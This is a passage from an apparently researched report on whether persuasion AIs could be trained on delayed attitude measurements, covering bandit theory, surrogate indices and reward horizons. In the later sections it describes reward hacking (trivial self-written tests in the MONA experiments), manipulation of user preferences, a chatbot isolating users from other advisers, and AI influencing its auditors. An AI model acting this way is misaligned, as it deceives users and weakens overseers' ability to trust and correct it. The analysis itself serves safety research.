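These ratings are still useful if the current version would write similar replies. The developer can weight each old conversation by the probability that the current version would produce its replies, divided by the probability that the old version would. If the current version is half as likely as the old one to write each of the six replies in a conversation, the weight is 0.5⁶, or 1/64, so the conversation hardly counts. The current version may also write replies that the old one never produced, and weighting can't supply ratings for those.

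Evidence is mixed on how much the age of the data matters when training language models to solve problems. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of outputs rose from 4 to 16. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also reports that older data slowed early improvement. But with the method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the maximum age of the data rose from about 8 updates to about 128. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system that accepted data up to 32 updates old, concludes that the effect depends on the task.

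*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Old outputs still contain useful information, and training becomes unstable mainly because of updates that discourage outputs the current model now rarely produces. A developer might therefore be able to use old conversations selectively.

These results are only a rough guide to persuasion. A weekly release can include far more than 128 training updates. Also, the solution to a mathematical problem stays correct, while a reply about nuclear power may persuade people in January but not in November.

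### When a delay keeps costing more

The theory of bandit problems helps explain when a system can learn from late results without losing too much. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among fixed options, such as ten messages, and observes only the result of the one it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compares two settings. In the stochastic setting, each message's results vary at random around a fixed average. In the adversarial setting, the results can follow any pattern, including the one that misleads the program most, even if there is no actual opponent.

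In the stochastic setting, an old result is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues therefore store the results for each message in a queue and feed them to an ordinary learning algorithm as if they had just arrived. If the algorithm asks for a message whose queue is empty, the program keeps using that message until a result comes in. For each inferior message, the delay adds at most

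(shortfall from the best message) × (largest number of results outstanding)

Suppose the program chooses between two messages once a week, and one has a lasting effect 1 pp smaller than the other. With 43 results outstanding, the delay reduces the total effect over all weeks by at most 43 pp. That averages about 0.4 pp a week if the program runs for two years, and 0.04 pp a week if it runs for 20.

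In the adversarial setting, old results can be misleading, so Joulani and colleagues use a different method. With a delay of 43 weeks, they would run 44 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its previous result before its next turn. No copy experiences a delay, but each learns from only a forty-fourth of the results. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices n, the total becomes

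44 × √(n ÷ 44) ≈ 6.6 × √n

The delay multiplies the regret by 6.6, however long the program runs.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this was the best possible result for bandits, and later research improved on it. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that the delay and the number of options contribute separately. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret for K options, T choices and a delay of d is

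√(K × T) + √(d × T)

For ten messages and 520 weekly choices, this is 72 + 150 = 222, or about three times the regret without delay. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) gives an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate and does not need the delays in advance.

The two settings still differ, but multiplication no longer best describes how. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that delay adds regret in both settings, and that the added regret keeps growing over time only in the adversarial one. Their algorithm comes close to the best rate in either setting without requiring advance information about which one applies.

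People may forget arguments at much the same rate from year to year, but the news changes, and rival campaigns adapt their messages. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if conditions change abruptly about as often as results arrive, every result is obsolete when it arrives and the program can't learn from it. A six-month election campaign would have this problem if it relied on ratings collected after ten months.

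New topics also make the delay more harmful. In *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) studied online shops that keep adding new books. If the books come from a fixed distribution, regret grows with the delay plus the number of books, but if new books arrive unpredictably, it can grow with the delay times that number. New policy issues and weekly versions of a system resemble the unpredictable case, because each one replaces the options whose results the developer is still waiting for.

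Mann and colleagues also argue that the number of decisions before the first result matters more than the number of days. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a week would complete 4.3 million before the first ten-month rating arrived. Early signals can reduce the effect of this delay, but Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) show in *Delayed Bandits* that they don't help if their relationship to the late outcome can change arbitrarily.

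### Which reply deserves the credit

In bandit theory, each choice has its own result. Conversations in the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had a median of six turns, and the follow-up provides one rating for the whole conversation. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extends the theory to tasks with several steps, but its program eventually receives the loss from each step. A participant can't report ten months later how much the third reply still contributes to their opinion.

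A randomized comparison with a neutral chat solves part of the problem, because it separates the average effect of the whole conversation from news, friends and other influences. But if rivals respond by contacting the people the system persuaded, the rivals' influence becomes part of that effect.

The developer can find out which turn mattered by also randomizing each reply to be either persuasive or neutral. Comparing everyone who received a persuasive third reply with everyone who received a neutral one gives the average effect of the third reply, and the same participants can be used for all six comparisons. If the 1.9 pp divides equally among the six turns, each contributes about 0.3 pp. Detecting an effect that small would take about 70,000 returning participants, which means recruiting about 103,000, under the same assumptions as before.

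This works only if the contributions roughly add up. A statistic in the fourth reply may persuade someone only because the second reply answered their main objection, and detecting such combinations requires many more people. The same difficulty arises across conversations. Someone who talks to the system every week will have about 43 more conversations before the first one is rated ten months later, and any of them may have changed or reinforced the opinion.

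It is even harder to learn which people a reply works for. Suppose the reply's effect differs between two equal halves of the population by as much as the average effect. A developer needs four times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the average effect. The effect on any one individual remains unknown however many people take part.

Developers often avoid dividing credit among replies by giving every reply the final score of its conversation. Over many conversations, useful replies should appear more often in the high-scoring ones. But with the standard deviation and correlation used above, one person's rating typically changes by about 16 points without any persuasion, about eight times the late effect.

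Human persuaders did not learn much from such scores either, even when they received them immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that included transcripts of their earlier conversations and showed how much each participant's attitude had changed. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The tool also let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written, so the study did not isolate the effect of the scores. It still gives some reason to doubt that persuaders can learn much from the result of a single conversation.

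### People who never answer

Joulani and colleagues assume that the delay doesn't depend on the result, and their guarantee for random delays requires a finite average delay. If someone never answers the follow-up, the delay is infinite, and people may not answer because the conversation annoyed them. If the developer drops these people from the data, the system can earn a higher reward by driving them away.

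In this invented example, each message reaches 100 people and either changes a person's opinion by 10 points or has no effect. Message A does not influence who returns, but message B irritates the people it fails to persuade.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose opinion changes | 50 | 40 |
| True average change | 5 points | 4 points |
| Changed people who return | 35 | 28 |
| Unchanged people who return | 35 | 12 |
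| Average change among those who return | 5 points | 7 points |

Message A is better, but a system that learns only from returning participants would choose B. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, which also appears with 100,000 people per message.

Counting every missing person as unchanged gives the right order here, with 3.5 points for A and 2.8 for B. But if B's persuaded participants became so attached to the study that 38 of the 40 returned, B would score 3.8 and overtake A without persuading anyone else. Reweighting and bounds can reduce these errors, but the system may find messages that exploit the errors that remain.

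Conversation partners can affect who leaves a study, even within minutes. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4% to 5% of participants left without giving a final rating. Significantly fewer left after talking to AI or having the neutral chat than after talking to human persuaders. The AI's advantage held up when the researchers bounded the possible bias. But no system in these experiments was rewarded based on who returned, so the equal return rates at the follow-up are weak evidence that a system rewarded that way wouldn't affect who returns.

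### What more money would change

The sample size depends mainly on money and access to participants. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget, their schedule and the Prolific survey platform allowed, and their four experiments had 6,923 participants to persuade. Even with a bigger budget, they might not have found 143,000 participants per version. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could reach that many if enough of them answered its surveys.

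A developer can also spend money to reduce the problem of missing ratings, either by paying people more to return or by choosing a random tenth of those who stayed away and trying hard to reach them. If nearly all of that tenth answer, each can represent ten of the people who stayed away. The developer can also pay for randomized comparisons, which estimate an average reply's contribution but not the effect on one person.

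A developer can test many versions at once and keep the one with the largest lasting effect, but testing its successors takes another ten months, whatever the budget. Ten-month ratings are therefore a poor reward for a system that changes every week. They are better suited to an occasional choice between versions that differ a great deal, on issues where opinions and opposing arguments change slowly.

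The obstacles are much smaller at one month. In the 2025 study, about 39% of the effect remained by then, so a developer would need about 6.6 times as many ratings as for an immediate reward, before accounting for dropout. The system would be only about four versions ahead of the one people had rated. Although ten-month rewards are impractical, overseers should not rule out that developers can train for effects that last several weeks.

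## Replacing the late measurement with an early one

Finding out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer can take years, so doctors testing one often use the size of patients' tumours after a few months as a surrogate. A developer who can't wait ten months for each rating could also use a surrogate, such as people's attitudes after three days. This only helps if the messages that do well on the surrogate also have larger lasting effects.

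### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which a surrogate can replace the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on his condition, which in simplified form is:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing whether the patient received the treatment must not help them predict the outcome. For example, if tumour size is the surrogate for survival, patients with tumours of the same size must have the same chance of survival with or without the drug. If the drug also damages the heart, the condition fails, however closely tumour size correlates with survival in other patients.

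The attitude people report right after a conversation is unlikely to meet this condition. Someone who has rated a policy at 60 for years will probably give a similar rating next year, while someone whom a chatbot has just moved from 47 to 60 may well drift back. Both have the same surrogate value, 60, but knowing who talked to the chatbot helps predict their later ratings.

The error can be large. Suppose ratings ten months apart have a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread when nobody tries to persuade people. Each extra point in the first rating is then associated with 0.6 extra points in the second, on average. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the immediate effect was 12.9 pp, so this relationship predicts a lasting effect of 7.7 pp, about four times the 1.9 pp they measured. If baseline and immediate ratings have a correlation of 0.8, including baseline ratings lowers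 the prediction to 4.3 pp, which is still above the top of the measured interval.

### Combining several early measures

A treatment can affect the outcome in several ways, and a single surrogate may capture only one of them. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore combine several early measures into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. They fit the prediction on people whose early and late results are both available, then apply it to the participants of a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups. In the simplest version, each early effect gets a weight:

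predicted late effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Besides random assignment, the method assumes surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together. Comparability means that the early measures predict the late outcome the same way in the old data and the new experiment. This assumption could fail if an index fitted on opinions about nuclear power in a quiet year were used during an election campaign.

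Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside the long-term Riverside results and fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places. The table shows how well they could have predicted the nine-year effect from the early results.

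| Early data used | Early effect taken as the prediction | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 9 months | 10.4 pp | 4.2 pp |
| 18 months | 11.7 pp | 6.1 pp |
| 3 years | 10.8 pp | 6.5 pp |

With 18 months of data, the early effect was nearly twice the nine-year average effect, while the index estimated that average almost exactly. With nine months of data or less, the index's estimate was too low. Among people with the same early records, long-term results still differed clearly between the programme and control groups, so the surrogacy assumption failed.

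Two features of this test made the task easier than it would be for persuasion. The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, so part of the outcome was already known. The other three places had also run the programme, so the data used to build the index included people who had taken part in it. An index for persuasion would also need data from people whom someone had tried to persuade, because the ordinary stability of opinions is a poor guide to how quickly a new change fades.

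Prentice's condition also can't be tested in the new experiment until the late outcome is measured. An evaluator can only check it in earlier experiments and hope it still holds.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even indicate the wrong direction for an effect. In an invented example, doctors test a drug that brings a blood marker back to normal. Patients with a normal marker are less likely to die within five years.

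| | Patients with a normal marker | Deaths with a normal marker | Deaths with an abnormal marker | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Predicted from the marker | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| With the drug | 80% | 16% | 26% | 18% |

The drug improves the marker, and patients with a normal marker die less often, whether or not they take the drug. Judging by the marker, deaths should fall from 15% to 12%. But the drug also has a side effect that adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, so deaths rise to 18%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

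The paradox can arise without a side effect. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), an index can overestimate the late effect even if the early measures capture everything the treatment does, because something else may influence both early and late results. For example, people interested in politics may remember more of a conversation and also hold more stable opinions. An index fitted on their answers would attribute stability to memory when it comes from their interest. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also modifies the method to deal with hidden influences of this kind.

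On online platforms, the early effect of a change has sometimes reversed later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people had watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years.

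Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare and that published research makes them look more common than they are, because a reversal is a more interesting result. They also acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence, since platforms run few long experiments and reserve many of them for their most important changes.

### Two weeks instead of two months at Netflix

Netflix has tested surrogate indices on a large scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation software, each of which had been compared with the existing version on randomly chosen members. It tested whether an index based only on the first 14 days of an outcome would have led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of that outcome.

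The two conclusions agreed in about 95% of cases. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the versions with such a benefit. None of the versions that would have been launched proved significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so an index that never found an effect would have agreed in 79% of cases. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, the two can have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

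Netflix also had an easier problem than an evaluator of persuasion. Its outcome was an average over all 63 days, and the first 14 days made up 22% of that average. The new software kept running throughout, while a persuasive conversation ends and its effect must last on its own. These results support using early data to evaluate a permanent change to a service, but they provide little evidence about whether early data can predict how fast the effect of a single conversation fades.

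### Updating predictions as results arrive

A learning system can update its prediction of the final result whenever new data arrive, instead of relying on one early measurement or waiting for the result itself. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed this method for podcast recommendations at Spotify in *Impatient Bandits*. They wanted to recommend new shows that people would keep listening to, and measured success as the number of days a person returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it.

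Their method first learns from 200 older shows how listening on the early days goes with listening later. It then starts each new show with the average of the older ones and adjusts the estimate as daily data come in:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (early listening observed − early listening expected)

The weight w is large if early listening predicted later listening well among the older shows, and small if only a few people have tried the new show, because their behaviour may be due to chance. To choose a recommendation, the program draws a random value for each show from the range still plausible for it and picks the show with the highest value, so shows with uncertain prospects can still be recommended.

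With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the differences between shows, and the first month explained 95%. In simulations with 200 other shows, McDonald and colleagues compared their method with one that used only whether listeners returned on the second day. The two did about equally well for a month, but then the second-day method stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best. A program that waited for complete results did badly for the first 60 days.

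In a second paper of the same name, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report a randomized test of the method on Spotify's users. For recently released shows, each recommendation seen led to more than 50% more days and minutes of listening over 60 days than in the comparison group. Across all shows, days rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, but slightly fewer people tried a new show. The comparison group's software waited 60 days for complete results and gave every newer show the same default value. The 50% therefore measures the benefit of early information over no early information, not over a simple surrogate.

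The method depends heavily on the older shows. In a simulation without what it had learned from them, it did about as badly as waiting. To use it for persuasion, a developer would need complete follow-ups on many messages. Measuring the ten-month effect of each of 200 messages with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points would take about 133,000 recruits plus a large control group, assuming the same variation and return rate as before. Spotify also records listening automatically, while a researcher has to ask people about their attitudes, and each survey may remind them of the conversation.

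Mann and colleagues tested what happens when the link between early and late results is imperfect. Their program predicted whether a software project would receive at least three updates in three weeks, using the number in the first week as the early measure. It multiplied two sets of probabilities:

P(late result | project) = sum over early results of P(early result | project) × P(late result | early result)

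This assumes that the project makes no difference once the early result is known, which is Prentice's condition again. When the researchers switched from quiet to busy projects, the program recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that ignored the early results. But the same early result was now followed by different late results, so some error remained. A third program, which could correct the prediction for each project as late results arrived, made smaller errors.

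In a second test, on an online marketplace with a fairly stable set of products, the program that ignored the early results did better than the one that relied on them entirely, and about as well as the one with the correction. A developer who uses a surrogate should therefore keep collecting late results, because the correction requires them.

### Early measures of persuasion

Attitude after three days is the most obvious surrogate for attitude after ten months. By then, some of the wish to please the researchers may have passed, and any change that fades within hours has gone. But three days may still be too early. On the two decay curves that fit the results for AI conversations, 79% to 90% of the effect would remain after three days. Most of the fading would happen later, so a three-day rating could hardly show which messages have lasting effects. It would be more informative for campaign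 advertisements whose effect has a half-life of four days, because about 40% of that effect would already have gone.

Recall and certainty are easy to measure, but they are less direct measures of the outcome. People can remember a message after its effect on them has faded, and false stories can leave people more confident than false figures do. Behaviour has the advantage of requiring people to give something up, but in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a large difference in donations right after the conversation had almost disappeared 4.5 months later. What people choose to do on their own a week later, such as looking up more information, may be a better sign of lasting persuasion, but an evaluator would have to test that.

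Combining these measures into an index should help if each captures a different reason why effects last. The weight on each measure still has to be estimated, and the index can go wrong if the weights are estimated from the wrong comparison.

### Comparing messages instead of people

An evaluator choosing between messages needs a surrogate that predicts which messages have larger lasting effects. A surrogate that predicts which people keep an effect may not do this. In this invented example, equal numbers of people receive each of two messages, and the figures are changes after a month relative to the control group.

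| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People who remember the message | 60% | 40% |
| Change among those who remember it | 4 pp | 6 pp |
| Change among those who don't | 1 pp | 3 pp |
| Average lasting effect | 2.8 pp | 4.2 pp |

For both messages, people who remember the message have changed more than people who don't. In the whole sample, the average change is 4.8 pp among those who remember their message and 2.2 pp among those who don't. An index based on these averages would predict 3.8 pp for A and 3.2 pp for B, ranking the wrong message first.

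Sigerson and colleagues report that the experts at the workshop reached a similar conclusion about online services. They generally prefer surrogates learned from many experiments to those learned from differences between users. Differences between users can mislead because someone with a lot of free time uses a service more both this week and next year, whatever the company changes. A researcher learning from experiments instead treats each one as a data point and compares its early effect with its late one. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix checked a new measure this way on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it planned to run, and then adopted it.

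But this needs many experiments. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) finds that using totals for whole experiments instead of individual data relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, but requires at least as many experiments as there are early measurements, and typically far more. Even a single surrogate is hard to check with a few messages. If the early and late effects of 18 messages have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.78, even when every effect is measured perfectly.

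Measurement error can also create a relationship where none exists. Suppose 50 messages have no effect. By chance, some treated groups contain more supporters of the policy than the control group, and these supporters give higher ratings in both surveys. Messages with higher early estimates will then tend to have higher late estimates too. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants, including the controls, into two halves. They estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so the two estimates don't share chance errors. Chance errors still make the relationship look flatter than it is, though less so in larger experiments.

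In persuasion research, Coppock's 18 experiments come close to this test for one surrogate, the immediate effect. Retention differed so much between messages that multiplying each immediate effect by the average retention ratio would give badly wrong predictions for many messages. A later measurement may work better, because the average effect of the five articles in his newspaper experiment hardly changed after the tenth day. However, that average doesn't show whether the ranking of the articles changed.

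The closest evidence on recall comes from the last video experiment by Maertens and colleagues, where the best-remembered of three versions was not the most effective. Three versions are too few to reject recall as a surrogate, but the result gives no reason to trust it. Before relying on recall, certainty or behaviour, an evaluator should find or run a test of that measure on many messages of the same kind, with a similar delay.

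Some persuasion researchers now use language models as simulated listeners, and nobody should assume that these forget as people do.

### When a system is trained on the surrogate

A surrogate that works across many ordinary messages can fail once a system learns to increase it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, most advertisements are informative, so people who click on one are more likely to buy the product, and clicks are a useful surrogate for sales. But a misleading headline can attract just as many clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. The old data contain few advertisements like this, so they don't reveal the problem.

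Sigerson and colleagues call the same problem "metric gaming". A company may find that users who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it will raise activity on day 7 but may not raise activity on day 60.

A good surrogate can become a poor one when the system changes the messages it produces. Suppose the surrogate is the sum of the lasting effect and an unrelated part, such as people's ability to repeat a slogan. Among ordinary messages, the lasting effect has a standard deviation of 1 pp and the unrelated part 0.5 pp. The correlation between surrogate and lasting effect is then 0.89, and a message that scores 5 pp higher on the surrogate has on average a 4 pp larger lasting effect. If the system then finds new ways to raise the unrelated part, and that part's standard deviation grows to 2 pp, the correlation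 falls to 0.45. A message that scores 5 pp higher now has on average only a 1 pp larger lasting effect. The original test of the surrogate was correct for ordinary messages, but it doesn't apply to the messages the system now produces.

Adding surrogates makes this harder. In the advertising example, measuring how long people stay on the website as well as whether they click would expose many misleading headlines. But a system can still learn to raise both measures, and the messages it selects may score higher than any message in the original test. The index's predictions for those messages would then fall outside the range of its data, where nobody has checked their accuracy.

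The evaluator therefore has to follow up the messages the system has selected. This takes far fewer people than using late ratings as the reward, because the evaluator only needs to check whether the predicted effect is there. About 1,430 recruits in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one that remained after ten months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a few long experiments can be enough to evaluate a surrogate, even when there are too few to build one. The evaluator has to repeat the check after further training, because the system may have found new ways to raise the surrogate.

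## Deciding how far ahead a system's reward should look

A reward that counts only what happens during a conversation favours changes that fade. Counting later results corrects this bias, but it also rewards a system for having a lasting influence on people. So a developer has to decide whether lasting influence is acceptable at all, as well as how to measure it.

### What a longer horizon corrects

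The horizon is the period over which later rewards count when a system learns which action to take. Developers can set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value of an action = reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

If each step is a week and γ is 0.9, a reward ten months away counts about 1% as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, it counts about 65% as much.

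Clickbait is a simple case where a longer horizon helps. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system whose misleading headlines attract clicks at first but make users lose trust in its recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the simulated shop, a similar problem showed up in later ratings, after customers found out that the chatbot had exaggerated.

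Later feedback works in these cases because the harm eventually shows up in people's behaviour or ratings. It doesn't help if people never discover the problem, or if the system has changed what they like.

A longer horizon can also reward influence that a shorter one would not. Suppose a chatbot spends ten conversations discouraging a user from asking anyone else for advice. Its rating is 1 point lower than it would otherwise be in each of those conversations, then 0.5 points higher in each later one because the user has nothing to compare it with. The chatbot needs 20 more conversations to recover the 10 points it lost. Training over 15 conversations would therefore not reward this strategy, but training over 50 would, with a net gain of 10 points.

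Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases in which influence can't be undone. If people's average rating after the influence is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, influence is always the best strategy when the horizon is long enough.

### Whose judgement counts when people change

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, but he returns to his original view at the next step if it stops.

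Bob rates a conspiracy recommendation at −100 in his original state and at +100 once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The table shows the total over ten steps if the system always recommends conspiracy theories, assuming doing nothing scores 0.

| Whose rating counts | Total | Best strategy for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Influence him |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Influence him |
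| Bob's at the start, if he rejects conspiracy theories | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the start, if he already believes them | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Keep him a believer |

If the system is rewarded by Bob's rating at each moment, influencing him increases its reward only from the third step onwards, so a very short horizon would protect him. If it is rewarded by his final rating, influencing him increases its reward even when there is only one step, because the system changes the person who judges it. Using his initial rating protects him only if he starts out rejecting conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer and later changes his mind by chance, the system's best strategy is to change it back.

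The influence on Bob fades after one step, but the incentive remains because the system can repeat its recommendation. Rapid decay therefore offers little protection from a system that people use every day.

A reward based on attitudes ten months after a conversation is most like using Bob's final rating. The participant who answers the follow-up is the person the system tried to change, and the reward increases with how much of that change remains.

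Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows influence only if every possible version of the person prefers the result to having no system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

They do not conclude that all influence is bad, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots to change. The same ratings could come from someone who dislikes exercise at first and later values it, and many people would approve of that influence. A developer therefore can't decide from the ratings alone which influence is legitimate.

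### Approving each step in advance

A developer can instead train a system one step at a time and let people judge where each step is likely to lead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system learns to maximize

reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but they must give the approval without observing what the action leads to. The system therefore gains nothing from a long-term plan unless each step looks good to the overseer.

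In the main experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program and received a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed.

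With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also influenced how the model wrote its tests. It learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which a poor program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the reward for the program did not influence how it learned to write tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the tests it had not written.

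Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each method. The model was already good at such problems, so they had to instruct it to behave like a bad programmer at the start. The size of the improvement may therefore not apply elsewhere.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of late feedback. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and to use this tone in its decision, but MONA prevented this.

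The problem returned when the researchers based the approval on an outcome. They gave each summary to a fixed model, had it make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The model in training learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against using hindsight feedback for future systems much more capable than people.

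This is a serious objection to rewarding a system for participants' attitudes at a follow-up, because participants are in a similar position to the fixed model. They read what the system writes, and their later answer determines its reward. In the simulated shop, customers at least learned facts about the product that the chatbot did not control. A follow-up on a policy may not give participants any new facts.

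MONA would not correct the bias towards short-lived effects if the immediate reward were still attitude change after a conversation. The overseer's approval would have to correct it, but people are not good at predicting which messages will have lasting effects. Approval does not have to be perfect, though. In a simple grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and could still find a horizon at which the program did its task without cheating. Larger errors required a longer horizon.

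The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply if the overseer likes the result, and it has an incentive to make the overseer expect good consequences. MONA may also miss good strategies that people do not recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is more useful.

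Developers can measure late effects without training on them. They could reward a persuasion system for replies that an overseer judges honest and useful, and use follow-ups only to check how the system affects people. This separation is hard to maintain because a developer who repeatedly discards versions with small late effects is again selecting for lasting influence, only more slowly.

### Decisions made before the effect fades

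Some decisions come too soon for decay to matter. If a persuasive effect has a half-life of four days, more than 99% of it remains after an hour, so someone who votes, donates or transfers money within that hour does so under almost the full effect. The vote still counts and the money may be gone even if their opinion later returns to where it started.

In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the fundraisers did. The effect of the persuasion was no longer detectable months later, but Save the Children kept the original donations.

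Persuasion could also change the result of a vote held immediately afterwards. In the experiments on policy attitudes, 48% of participants who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. These figures include people who would have changed their answer anyway, and people may not vote the way they answer a survey.

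If a system's operator wants only donations, an immediate reward for each donation measures that outcome accurately, and a longer horizon would not improve it. A longer horizon could discourage the system from pressuring donors only if their later regret reduced the reward.

A ten-day waiting period before the decision would help, but perhaps not much, because more than half of the effect of an AI conversation would probably remain. Letting people cancel a payment would also let them act on information they find later.

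The decision may also concern the AI system itself. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could influence the people who audit them. A reviewer who approves a system after a persuasive exchange may have doubts the next day, when the system is already running.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

Some AI developers publish frameworks that describe which model abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

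The definition does not state how long a change must last. This makes sense for a payment or a vote, where a change of a few minutes can be enough. For beliefs, "substantially" could refer to the effect straight after a conversation or to what remains a month later. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the immediate effect and the effect remaining after ten months can differ by a factor of seven.

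Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The current version, 3.1, appeared on 17 April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

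Google DeepMind (2026), which calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, describes a test design that measures early effects. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to one of two conditions with AI. They then measure attitudes again, observe behaviour, ask further questions and debrief the participants. The design shows no later survey. Adding one would be difficult because participants who have learned in the debriefing that an AI was trying to manipulate them may discount what it told them. Postponing the debriefing would solve this, but it would leave participants with a possibly false belief for longer.

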